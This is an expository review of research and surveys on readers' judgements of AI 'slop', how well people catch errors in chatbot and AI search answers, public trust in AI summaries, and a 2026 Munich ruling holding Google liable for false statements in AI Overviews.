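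Professionals can agree about writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with a master's degree in writing chose the better written of two literary passages without knowing who wrote them. Their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for 516 other college-educated readers, which is about the same as for Shaib's editors. Choosing between two passages is probably easier than judging one on its own. When the AI passages came from models that had only been prompted, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the other readers leaned towards the AI's. Many readers may therefore think writing is good when an editor would call it slop.

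For answers to questions, factual errors and poor structure best predicted that an editor would call the text slop. For news articles, the best predictors were incoherence, unsuitable tone, low information density, irrelevance and bias. The difference makes sense, since someone looking up a date mainly needs to find the right date quickly. But the answers averaged only 55 words, which left little room for padding, so editors might have judged a chatbot's 500-word reply more like the news articles.

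The editors also had different priorities, so two people can both complain about slop when only one of them cares much about whether the text is true. On news, one editor's verdicts were linked to factual errors, low density, irrelevance and bias. Another's were linked only to low density, and the third's weren't reliably linked to any of the seven faults.

Models are poor substitutes for the editors. GPT-5 judged 8 percent of the texts to be slop overall, while people judged about a third to be slop. People agreed with 38 percent of GPT-5's slop labels, barely more than if it had labelled texts at random. It missed 88 percent of the texts that people called slop, so a developer who used it as a filter would keep most of what these editors disliked. Yet when the researchers asked about one fault at a time, GPT-5 found a faulty passage in 80 percent of the news articles, close to the editors'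 82 percent.

Models from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the texts. The editors' 36 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much AI writing from late 2026 they would call slop.

### Judging the text or its author

Researchers can test whether readers dislike a text or its origin by swapping the labels. Suppose readers prefer a passage labelled "human" to one labelled "AI". If they still prefer the same passage after the swap, they are responding to the writing, but if they now prefer the other one, they are responding to the supposed author.

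In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues tested how people judged AI and human texts, using rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. People couldn't tell the two apart when the texts were unlabelled. Once labels were added, they favoured texts marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30 percent, even when the labels were false.

Not every experiment finds that readers rate text lower when it is labelled as AI-written. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and told them that a person had written it, that AI had written it, or nothing about the author. The label made no difference to the average ratings, but it changed how much work people thought had gone into the story. Those who thought it took more work enjoyed it more. This fits the view that slop is text written without effort,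 though people may also assume that a story they enjoyed took longer to write.

Of these experiments, the one closest to AI answers used relationship advice. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written advice above human-written advice for overall quality, whichever label it carried. The researchers had expected the AI label to lower the ratings.

*Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) describes a clearer case of prejudice, in which readers' beliefs about who wrote a short synopsis affected how readable they found it. Readers scored the AI synopses lower for readability when they knew which ones were by AI. Other readers were told that AI had written every synopsis, when people had written half of them, and they gave both kinds lower scores for readability and ease of understanding.

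The label may matter more when people compare texts side by side. Zhu's raters compared labelled texts, while each of Todasco's readers saw only one story. If this explains the different results, readers will mark a chatbot reply down more for its origin when it is pasted among human answers on a forum than when it appears in a chatbot window. The experiments show that some readers rate the same words lower when they believe AI wrote them. But they measured preferences and ratings, not whether people would call a text slop, so they can't show how much of any particular complaint is about origin.

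Labeling a text as human-written can also raise readers' opinion of its author. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant learned that a report was entirely human-written and gave its author high ratings for intelligence, capability and sincerity.

Readers have to guess whether an unlabeled answer came from AI, and good writing can mislead them. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who compared pairs of human and AI texts tended to assume that the more readable one was human, but they found the human text more readable in only about 30 percent of pairs. Readers who assume this will accept polished AI answers as human and suspect AI when a person has written clumsily.

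### The errors programmers missed

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of whether readers notice mistakes in AI answers, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with the accepted human ones and with other sources. They found errors in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers, and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77 percent. The most common errors came from misunderstanding the question.

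Twelve programmers, most of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The researchers removed differences in formatting and didn't say which answer came from ChatGPT. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but couldn't look up the original Stack Overflow page or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, spending about four minutes on each pair of answers.

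The study's 12 participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time and missed the errors in its wrong answers 39 percent of the time. Seven of them said that its thorough, readable and apparently logical explanations had made wrong answers seem right. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77 percent were wrong, but ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so most would have been wrong even if participants had chosen at random.

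Participants correctly identified the ChatGPT answer 81 percent of the time, mainly from its formal language, structure and length. They were better at recognising AI writing than at finding its mistakes. The study found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors, but it had only 12 participants and could have missed a sizeable one.

GPT-3.5 is long outdated, so the 52 percent no longer describes ChatGPT. The 39 percent may also be too high or too low now. Newer models make fewer mistakes that are easy to spot, and their remaining errors could be harder to find. Later researchers have mostly avoided this problem by deciding in advance when the AI would be wrong.

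### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well 301 Americans could do this with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions and a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

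The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers, which users normally never see. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People's estimates were higher for it only 59 or 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed very little of it.

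In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right from wrong. With long explanations, they rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 54 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent with no explanation, a difference small enough to be chance. Padding can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, as well as waste the reader's time.

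Most participants knew little about the subjects, and those judging the short trivia answers were told not to look anything up, so they had little to go on besides the wording. Experts might react to length differently. Presentation also may not always matter. The later paper *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of an explanation made much difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

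Admitting doubt did help readers judge answers. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues counted only cases where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. Outside an experiment, though, a reader who doubts an answer can check other sources.

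Readers' confidence can also depend on how confident an AI system sounds. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements rose and fell with the confidence the system expressed. Those who had worked with a confident-sounding system stayed more confident after they stopped using it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using AI explanations or retrieved passages had an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even when they were wrong. Taking longer was barely correlated with accuracy (about 0.1).

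### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. It distinguishes this from deliberately handing over a task, as people do with a calculator.

Three experiments with a total of 1,372 people used seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

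In the first experiment, people who could use the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, and those who got more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident.

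The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20 percent in the group without rewards or feedback. The table gives the share of puzzles people solved, including those where they chose not to consult the chatbot.

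| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Rewards and feedback made people better at the puzzles overall, but didn't remove the harm from wrong advice. People who had them answered correctly about 19 percentage points less often when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. In the other group, the difference was about 12 points. Both figures are rough, because each person in the third experiment solved only one puzzle without a chatbot.

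The results also show why following a chatbot can be sensible. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, people with access to it in the first experiment would solve 0.71*q* + 0.32(1 − *q*) of them. When *q* is above about 36 percent, that is more than the 46 percent they solved alone. For the people with rewards and feedback, the threshold is about 53 percent. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten would be well above both thresholds, so the average user would gain by trusting it, at least on puzzles like these. But when the chatbot is wrong, some people who could have found the right answer themselves would accept its wrong one.

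"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. The experiments recorded people's answers but not their thinking, so someone who read the explanation carefully and was convinced by it would look the same as someone who copied the wrong answer without reading the explanation.

### Answers that stop people saying "I don't know"

A reader can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 participants, testing whether AI makes people less willing to do this. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let people decline to answer. They chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, and questions that it almost always answered wrongly.

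In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. In the second, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

The researchers also tried paying people 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. People could therefore expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50 percent confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI still declined only 2 percent of questions. Declining so rarely was reasonable given their average confidence of 74 percent, but they were too confident in the AI's answers.

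In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as an AI Overview does. Without payments, people who saw it declined 1 percent of questions, while people who didn't see it declined 35 percent. With payments, the figures were 7 and 39 percent. The answer affected people who hadn't chosen to consult an AI, so AI answers can mislead even people who never open a chatbot.

The test was deliberately unfair to the AI and to the people who trusted it. Participants had no reason to expect that nearly every answer would be wrong, and three stronger models often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments suggest that a model that guesses will make its readers guess when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know, but don't measure how often people are misled in ordinary use.

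### Learning which answers to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience not to trust a bad source. Participants answered hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, on their own, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group.

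When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one only 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 48 percent of the time even though it was consistently wrong, compared with 38 percent for the helpful one. The researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. People trusted the assistants a lot at first and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

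An assistant that argues for an assigned answer pushes it harder than an ordinary search summary does, so these percentages may not apply to AI Overviews. But people who read the overviews probably also need feedback to judge them well. A programmer often finds out that an answer was wrong when the code fails. Someone who asks about the history of a bridge may never find out, and can read hundreds of overviews without learning which kinds of question the overviews get wrong.

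Knowing that AI makes mistakes isn't enough to judge its answers well. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11 percent considered its results very trustworthy. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking its output said they did so at least some of the time.

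The survey's findings on checking are hard to compare with Pew's browsing records from two months earlier, in which people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on 1 percent of visits. People can check an answer without clicking its sources, and someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they check some of the time. The survey shows that most people know they should check, but not how often they do. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI can be wrong and preferred advice on how to check the results. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can't help a reader decide which one to check.

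### Whether people who complain of slop catch more errors

It isn't known whether readers who complain of slop are better at catching wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The odds of doing so were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation of additional trust. If people who complain of slop also trust AI less, they may catch more errors. But someone can dislike a chatbot's prose and still trust its facts or not check them.

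Enjoying hard thinking seems to help people judge AI answers, but the evidence is mixed. People who scored high on this trait were the best at resisting persuasion in Jones's experiments. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, high scorers consulted the chatbot less and solved more of the puzzles on which it was wrong. But when they did consult it, they weren't reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer, so some of their advantage may have come from working alone.

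Readers who reject more AI answers also don't necessarily judge them better. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people who thought they were better judges than an AI model departed further from its scores, and as its title indicates, people can be wrong to reject a model's judgement. Suppose ten of 100 answers are wrong. A reader who rejects 50 at random will catch about five errors and lose about 45 good answers. A reader who rejects only ten, five of them wrong, catches as many errors and loses only five good answers. A study that counted only the errors each reader caught would rate the two equally.

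Researchers tend to measure separately how sceptical people are of AI, whether they check its answers and how much they rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by which of the three they mainly examined, although some covered more than one. To link any of these to complaints about slop, researchers would need to ask the same people about both.

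A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people who complain about AI slop are good at judging AI answers. Researchers could first ask people how often they find AI answers to be slop, then show them right and wrong answers, each in a plain and a padded version. If the people who complain most reject the padded answers but believe the plain wrong ones, they are mainly judging style. If they catch more of the wrong answers than other people do in both versions, without rejecting more of the right ones, their complaints are a sign of good judgement.

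## What the judgement does to trust in search and chatbots

Someone can call AI answers slop and still act on several of them a day. Trust in an AI answer can mean what people tell a pollster, what they do with the answer, or how much belief its accuracy justifies. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a user who says she doesn't trust it acts on all 100 answers without checking. In practice she trusts it completely, including the ten times it is wrong. If her trust matched the chatbot's accuracy, she would accept the 90 right answers and check or reject the other ten. Her low opinion of chatbots doesn't help her do that, because it applies equally to all 100 answers.

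Talk of slop can protect readers, as some critics hope, only if it changes what people do, mainly when an answer is wrong. Surveys show that distrust of AI answers is common and has done little to slow the growth in their use, but they can't show how much of that distrust comes from talk of slop.

### What people tell pollsters

In August 2025, Pew Research Center asked Americans who had come across AI summaries in search results how much they trusted the information. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 53 percent had at least some trust in it, but only 6 percent trusted it a lot. Another 46 percent had little or no trust. Opinions of the summaries' usefulness were also lukewarm: 20 percent found them extremely or very useful, 52 percent somewhat useful, and 28 percent not very useful or not useful at all.

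The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys people about trust for its yearly Digital News Report. In the 2026 edition, a fifth of people across the countries surveyed trusted answers from AI chatbots, while 37 percent trusted the news in general, according to Press Gazette. In Britain, only 6 percent trusted chatbot answers.

The BBC got a very different result in Britain. In audience research published in October 2025, alongside its accuracy study with the EBU, just over a third of adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, and almost half of those under 35 did. The gap is probably due to the different questions rather than a sharp fall in British trust within a year. A person can reasonably trust a chatbot to shorten an article without trusting it to answer a question about the news.

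| Survey | People | Subject of the question | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Americans who had seen AI summaries | Information in the summaries | 53% at least some, 6% a lot |
| BBC, 2025 | British adults | AI's ability to summarise accurately | Just over a third |
| Press Gazette (on the Digital News Report), 2026 | People in all countries surveyed | Chatbots' answers | A fifth |
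| Press Gazette (on the Digital News Report), 2026 | People in Britain | Chatbots' answers | 6% |

These figures can't be joined into a trend because each comes from a different question, but the trend in use is clearer. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 59 percent of American adults saw the summaries often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45 percent a year earlier. Some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that the share who got news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9 to 15 percent over the same year. Distrust may have slowed this growth without stopping it.

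### Why people use what they distrust

Google counts more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode alone. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, about half of them daily, and 60 percent read AI search summaries. People have offered several explanations for why these tools are so widely used despite so much distrust.

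The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, based on a survey in six countries, lists speed and convenience among people's reasons for trusting AI answers. Those are reasons to use an answer rather than to believe it, but people seem to confuse the two. About three in ten American adults told Pew that chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5 percent said that chatbots make them less informed. People don't have to choose to use search summaries. They read them because they appear at the top of the page, so not all of the 60 percent who read them do so out of trust.

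People may also save chatbots for questions on which a mistake would do little harm. Their low use for news and politics seems to fit this pattern. Only 1 percent of Americans name chatbots as their preferred way of getting news, according to Haner, and Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8 percent of adults have used them for election information. But that 8 percent amounts to about one in six chatbot users, and many of the others may not have been looking for election information anywhere.

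The explanation doesn't fit health questions well. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that people increasingly ask chatbots about their own health, where a mistake can be serious. Google also showed an AI overview for 51 percent of the health queries in a late 2024 study, in which Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran more than 11,000 real queries of all kinds.

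It is also partly true that the people who distrust AI answers aren't the ones using them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, which also covers the Digital News Report, puts trust in AI-generated news at 44 percent among active users, compared with 20 percent for chatbot answers among people in general. Ten percent of people used chatbots for news weekly. If those are the same active users, they account for 4.4 of the 20 percentage points, and the other 15.6 come from everyone else, about 17 percent of whom trust chatbot answers. This comparison is rough because the two questions weren't identical. Americans who don't use chatbots also cite accuracy as a reason, though lack of interest is the most common one.

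Still, more than half of the active users didn't say they trust what they read. Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57 percent say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Users and sceptics aren't divided by age either. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, the highest share of any age group, yet 48 percent of them expect AI to harm society and only 14 percent expect it to do good. The question about society covers much more than AI-generated answers. Young adults were also the most likely to find search summaries very useful, but a person can find a tool useful and still think the world would be better without it.

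Trust also varies by topic. People in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey described their trust as conditional, and many said they check answers about health or politics. But some of this variation has little to do with AI. When Li and Aral asked Americans to rate answers on nine subjects, people trusted answers about climate change most and those about gun control least, whether or not they believed AI had written them.

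The best explanation is probably convenience together with partial trust. Of the Americans Pew asked about search summaries, 47 percent had some trust in them but not a lot, which is a sensible view of a source that is usually right. It is reasonable to use such a source as long as people check it when a mistake would matter, but few seem to. Only 4 percent regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder, and clicks on cited sources were just as rare in Pew's browsing records. Many people report partial trust but, as far as their clicks show, act much as they would if they trusted the answer fully.

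Even a reader who checks an answer may end up with more AI text. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to find out whether a story is true. Anyone who distrusts a chatbot's answer and looks it up on Google may well find an AI Overview at the top, perhaps based on the same mistaken page.

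### What links and warnings do to trust

If people rarely check answers, they have to base their trust on what they can see. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how the way an answer is presented affects trust when its words stay the same. In January 2024 they collected nine answers from Google's trial AI search, the forerunner of AI Overviews, to questions such as whether more gun control leads to less crime and how often adults need vaccines. They registered their hypotheses and method, then showed the answers to 4,927 American adults in March and April.

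The researchers randomly divided people into six groups. One read the answers labelled as AI-generated. Another read the same words laid out like one of Google's older featured snippets and was told that AI had not written them. The other four groups each read the AI version with one addition: links to sources, coloured marks for certainty, a figure for how many users had found it helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works. After each answer, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. People also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

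The table compares each version with the plain AI answer, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Certainty marks added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Helpfulness figure added | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of AI search added | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but their evidence is thin. The gap in trust was only 0.04 points, and the main calculation treated the nine ratings from each person as independent, which makes a small gap look more certain than it is. As a check, the researchers reassigned the group labels at random 500 times, and a trust gap at least this large appeared in about 27 percent of the reshuffles. For the gap in willingness to share, the figure was about 2 percent, which is much stronger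 evidence. The label may therefore discourage people from sharing an AI answer, which Martsinovich also advises against, more than from believing it.

The label did clearly lower trust on one topic, government policy to fight inflation. Google's system had mistakenly included measures against deflation, such as higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Both groups read this answer, but those who knew it came from AI trusted it less. Perhaps the label made them read more carefully, but with nine topics in the experiment, one such result could easily be due to chance.

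Links raised trust, and one bad link among them made no measurable difference. For seven of the nine answers, the researchers made a second version with one link replaced by a bad one. Five of the bad links were broken or invalid, and two led to irrelevant pages. People trusted these versions 0.02 points less, a difference small enough to be chance. The other links were still good, so this doesn't show that people would trust an answer with only bad links as much.

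Most people probably never found out, because they rarely opened the links. People whose AI answers had links clicked only about 0.33 times more per page than people who read the plain AI answer, so even if every extra click was on a link, they opened one on at most a third of pages. They gained confidence from seeing that an answer had sources, without reading them. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

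Marking only the doubtful statements in an answer lowered trust, but marking both doubtful and well-supported ones seems to have left it about the same. People saw either orange marks for doubtful statements alone, or a mixture of orange marks and green marks for well-supported statements. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with the mixture. If people saw each version about half the time, the average effect of −0.16 splits into roughly −0.33 for orange alone and +0.01 for the mixture. No group saw green marks alone, although the abstract states that certainty marks reduce trust "whether that confidence is high or low".

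A fall in trust isn't necessarily bad for the reader. The researchers marked statements in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online, so people were right to be warier of them. In Spatharioti's car-buying experiment, similar colours helped people to catch a wrong measurement. The two colours are meant to shift trust from doubtful statements to sound ones, but Li and Aral asked only about each answer as a whole, so their ratings can't show whether mixing the colours did this.

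These results, though, give a company that wants people to trust its product a reason to prefer links to warnings. Adding a link immediately raises trust a little, even if nobody has checked that the page supports the statement. Marking a statement as doubtful lowers trust in the answer and makes people less willing to share it. The company's figures never show the mistakes that warnings prevent. A company could also show people that other users liked an answer. In the experiment, answers with high helpfulness figures scored 0.21 points above those with low ones, even though the figures were random numbers.

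All of these effects are small, and a rating in a survey isn't a commercial decision. Not every company has hidden its doubts, since the green and orange colours that Li and Aral imitated came from Google's own chatbot. A company that gains trust with little effort may also lose it when users discover its mistakes, although those who don't check will be slow to do so. The incentive is weak, and how companies respond may depend on who bears the consequences of the mistakes.

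### Who gets the blame

In the BBC's audience research, people who saw errors in AI summaries of the news blamed news organisations as well as AI developers, even when the AI had caused the mistake. A reader who sees a false statement next to the BBC's name can't easily tell whether the BBC or the chatbot got it wrong. A link to a respected publisher can make an AI answer more believable, and it can also leave part of the blame with the publisher, which didn't write the answer and can't correct it.

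The EBU's De Tender has voiced a broader worry that people surrounded by unreliable AI material will stop trusting anything. They might instead turn to sources they know. The economist Filipe Campante and colleagues tested this with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, in an experiment published in 2025, by showing some of its readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. Those readers then reported less trust in news, including the newspaper's own. But they visited its website and app about 2.5 percent more often straight afterwards, and after five months slightly more of them had kept their subscriptions.

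Stated trust fell while trust in practice rose, which makes sense if readers compare sources. A newspaper can seem less reliable than it did last year and still be the best option left. But the experiment used images, and its participants already read a serious newspaper. People without that habit may respond to bad AI answers by looking things up less.

Surveys only partly support the idea that readers are returning to names they know. The University of Oxford reports that people still largely trust the news providers they know best, even though trust in news overall is at its lowest in ten years. But fewer people go to those providers first. In 2018, 54 percent of Americans said they would turn first to their preferred news organisation for breaking news. That share was lower in the Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, while the shares for search engines and social media had grown.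 Only 1 percent turned first to chatbots. Much of this shift began before AI answers existed, so slop can't be the main cause. Because of the shift, a trusted newspaper may now reach its readers through a results page with an AI summary at the top.

### Turning the answers off

The simplest response to distrust is not to use the tools. About half of American adults never use chatbots, and roughly seven in ten of those people told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. Only 5 percent thought it highly likely. People can scroll past search summaries, and 30 percent of adults say they don't read them. Younger people skip them less often, with 72 percent of adults under 30 reading them, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*.

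Readers can scroll past Google's overviews, but only if they remember to. Getting rid of the overviews takes a workaround, and some people will go to the trouble, as those who escaped AI Mode in Agarwal and Sen's experiment did.

Other search engines have made it easier to choose whether to see AI answers. By 2025 DuckDuckGo let people decide how often its AI answers appeared, including never. Kagi, which charges a subscription, wrote one when the user ended a query with a question mark, so there was no doubt that the user had requested it.

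Someone who switches off AI answers and sees only links can still open an AI-written page, such as one about Lily Ray's imaginary Google update. To address this, Kagi asked users in late 2025 to report AI-generated sites, which it could then move down its rankings. Such a filter has to identify AI text correctly, or it will also push down pages by people who write in a similar style.

Readers who avoid every AI answer to protect themselves from wrong ones also miss the right ones. For search, the loss seems small, judging by the satisfaction scores in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. It could be larger for someone who gives up a chatbot that answers questions no single web page covers.

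Institutions can refuse AI-generated answers on other people's behalf, as the schools that object to Google's overviews have tried to do. They can also hold companies responsible for what their systems publish. This doesn't depend on readers noticing errors, which is an advantage because they miss many.

### Holding Google to its own words

The clearest example so far is the Munich ruling of May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26) on the overviews that tied two publishers to scams. It followed a hearing on 23 April and became widely known in June. The publishers belong to a Munich media group, and one of them has 12 imprints, according to PPC Land. The overviews also said the business operated under changing names, as Vetrugno notes. Earlier in the year, the publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop. Google didn't correct the answers, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable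 for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

The court's order forbids Google from repeating specific false claims about the publishers. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, PPC Land reports. The order is an interim injunction, which courts use to stop harm before fully deciding a case, and it doesn't award the publishers damages.

For about two decades, German courts had treated search engines as only indirectly involved in what other people's pages say. Anyone defamed by a search result had to notify the company first, and the company became liable only if the violation was obvious and it failed to act. The Munich judges held Google directly liable because they regarded the overview as Google's own statement. They also denied Google the "host privilege", which protects services that store what other people have written. According to Security Management, a magazine for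 security professionals, the court found that the overviews aren't protected as free speech either, because an algorithm produces them and they aren't a person's opinion.

The publishers might have won under the older rule too, since they had notified Google and it hadn't fixed the problem. The new reasoning matters more for people who don't know what Google is telling others about them. A defamatory web page usually stays up, so its victim can find it and complain, but an overview can appear for one person's search and change or disappear by the next day. If Google were liable only after a complaint, many of these statements would harm someone before anybody could complain.

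Because the wording changes so often, Google can't prevent a repeat by blocking a particular sentence. It would have to check the meaning of each new answer or stop showing overviews for searches about the publishers. Turning off overviews is easy for two companies, but if courts applied the reasoning widely, Google might do the same for any person or small business about whom the web has little reliable information. Searches about them would no longer show a convenient summary, but those are also the searches where a mistaken or planted page can do the most damage.

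Google has defended the overviews as a reflection of information already on the web. That is true of an overview that repeats a false claim from a web page, but none of the pages linked in this one made the accusation. In June 2026 Google was set to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), so a higher court may reject some or all of the ruling's reasoning.

If the reasoning stands, companies will have less incentive to hide doubt. The judges objected, among other things, that the overview gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. Li and Aral's results suggest that such a hint makes readers trust a company somewhat less, but a confident false statement could now lead to a fine. The court didn't decide that a general warning would have been enough. To reduce its risk, a company could instead mark the particular statements its sources don't support,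 or leave them out.
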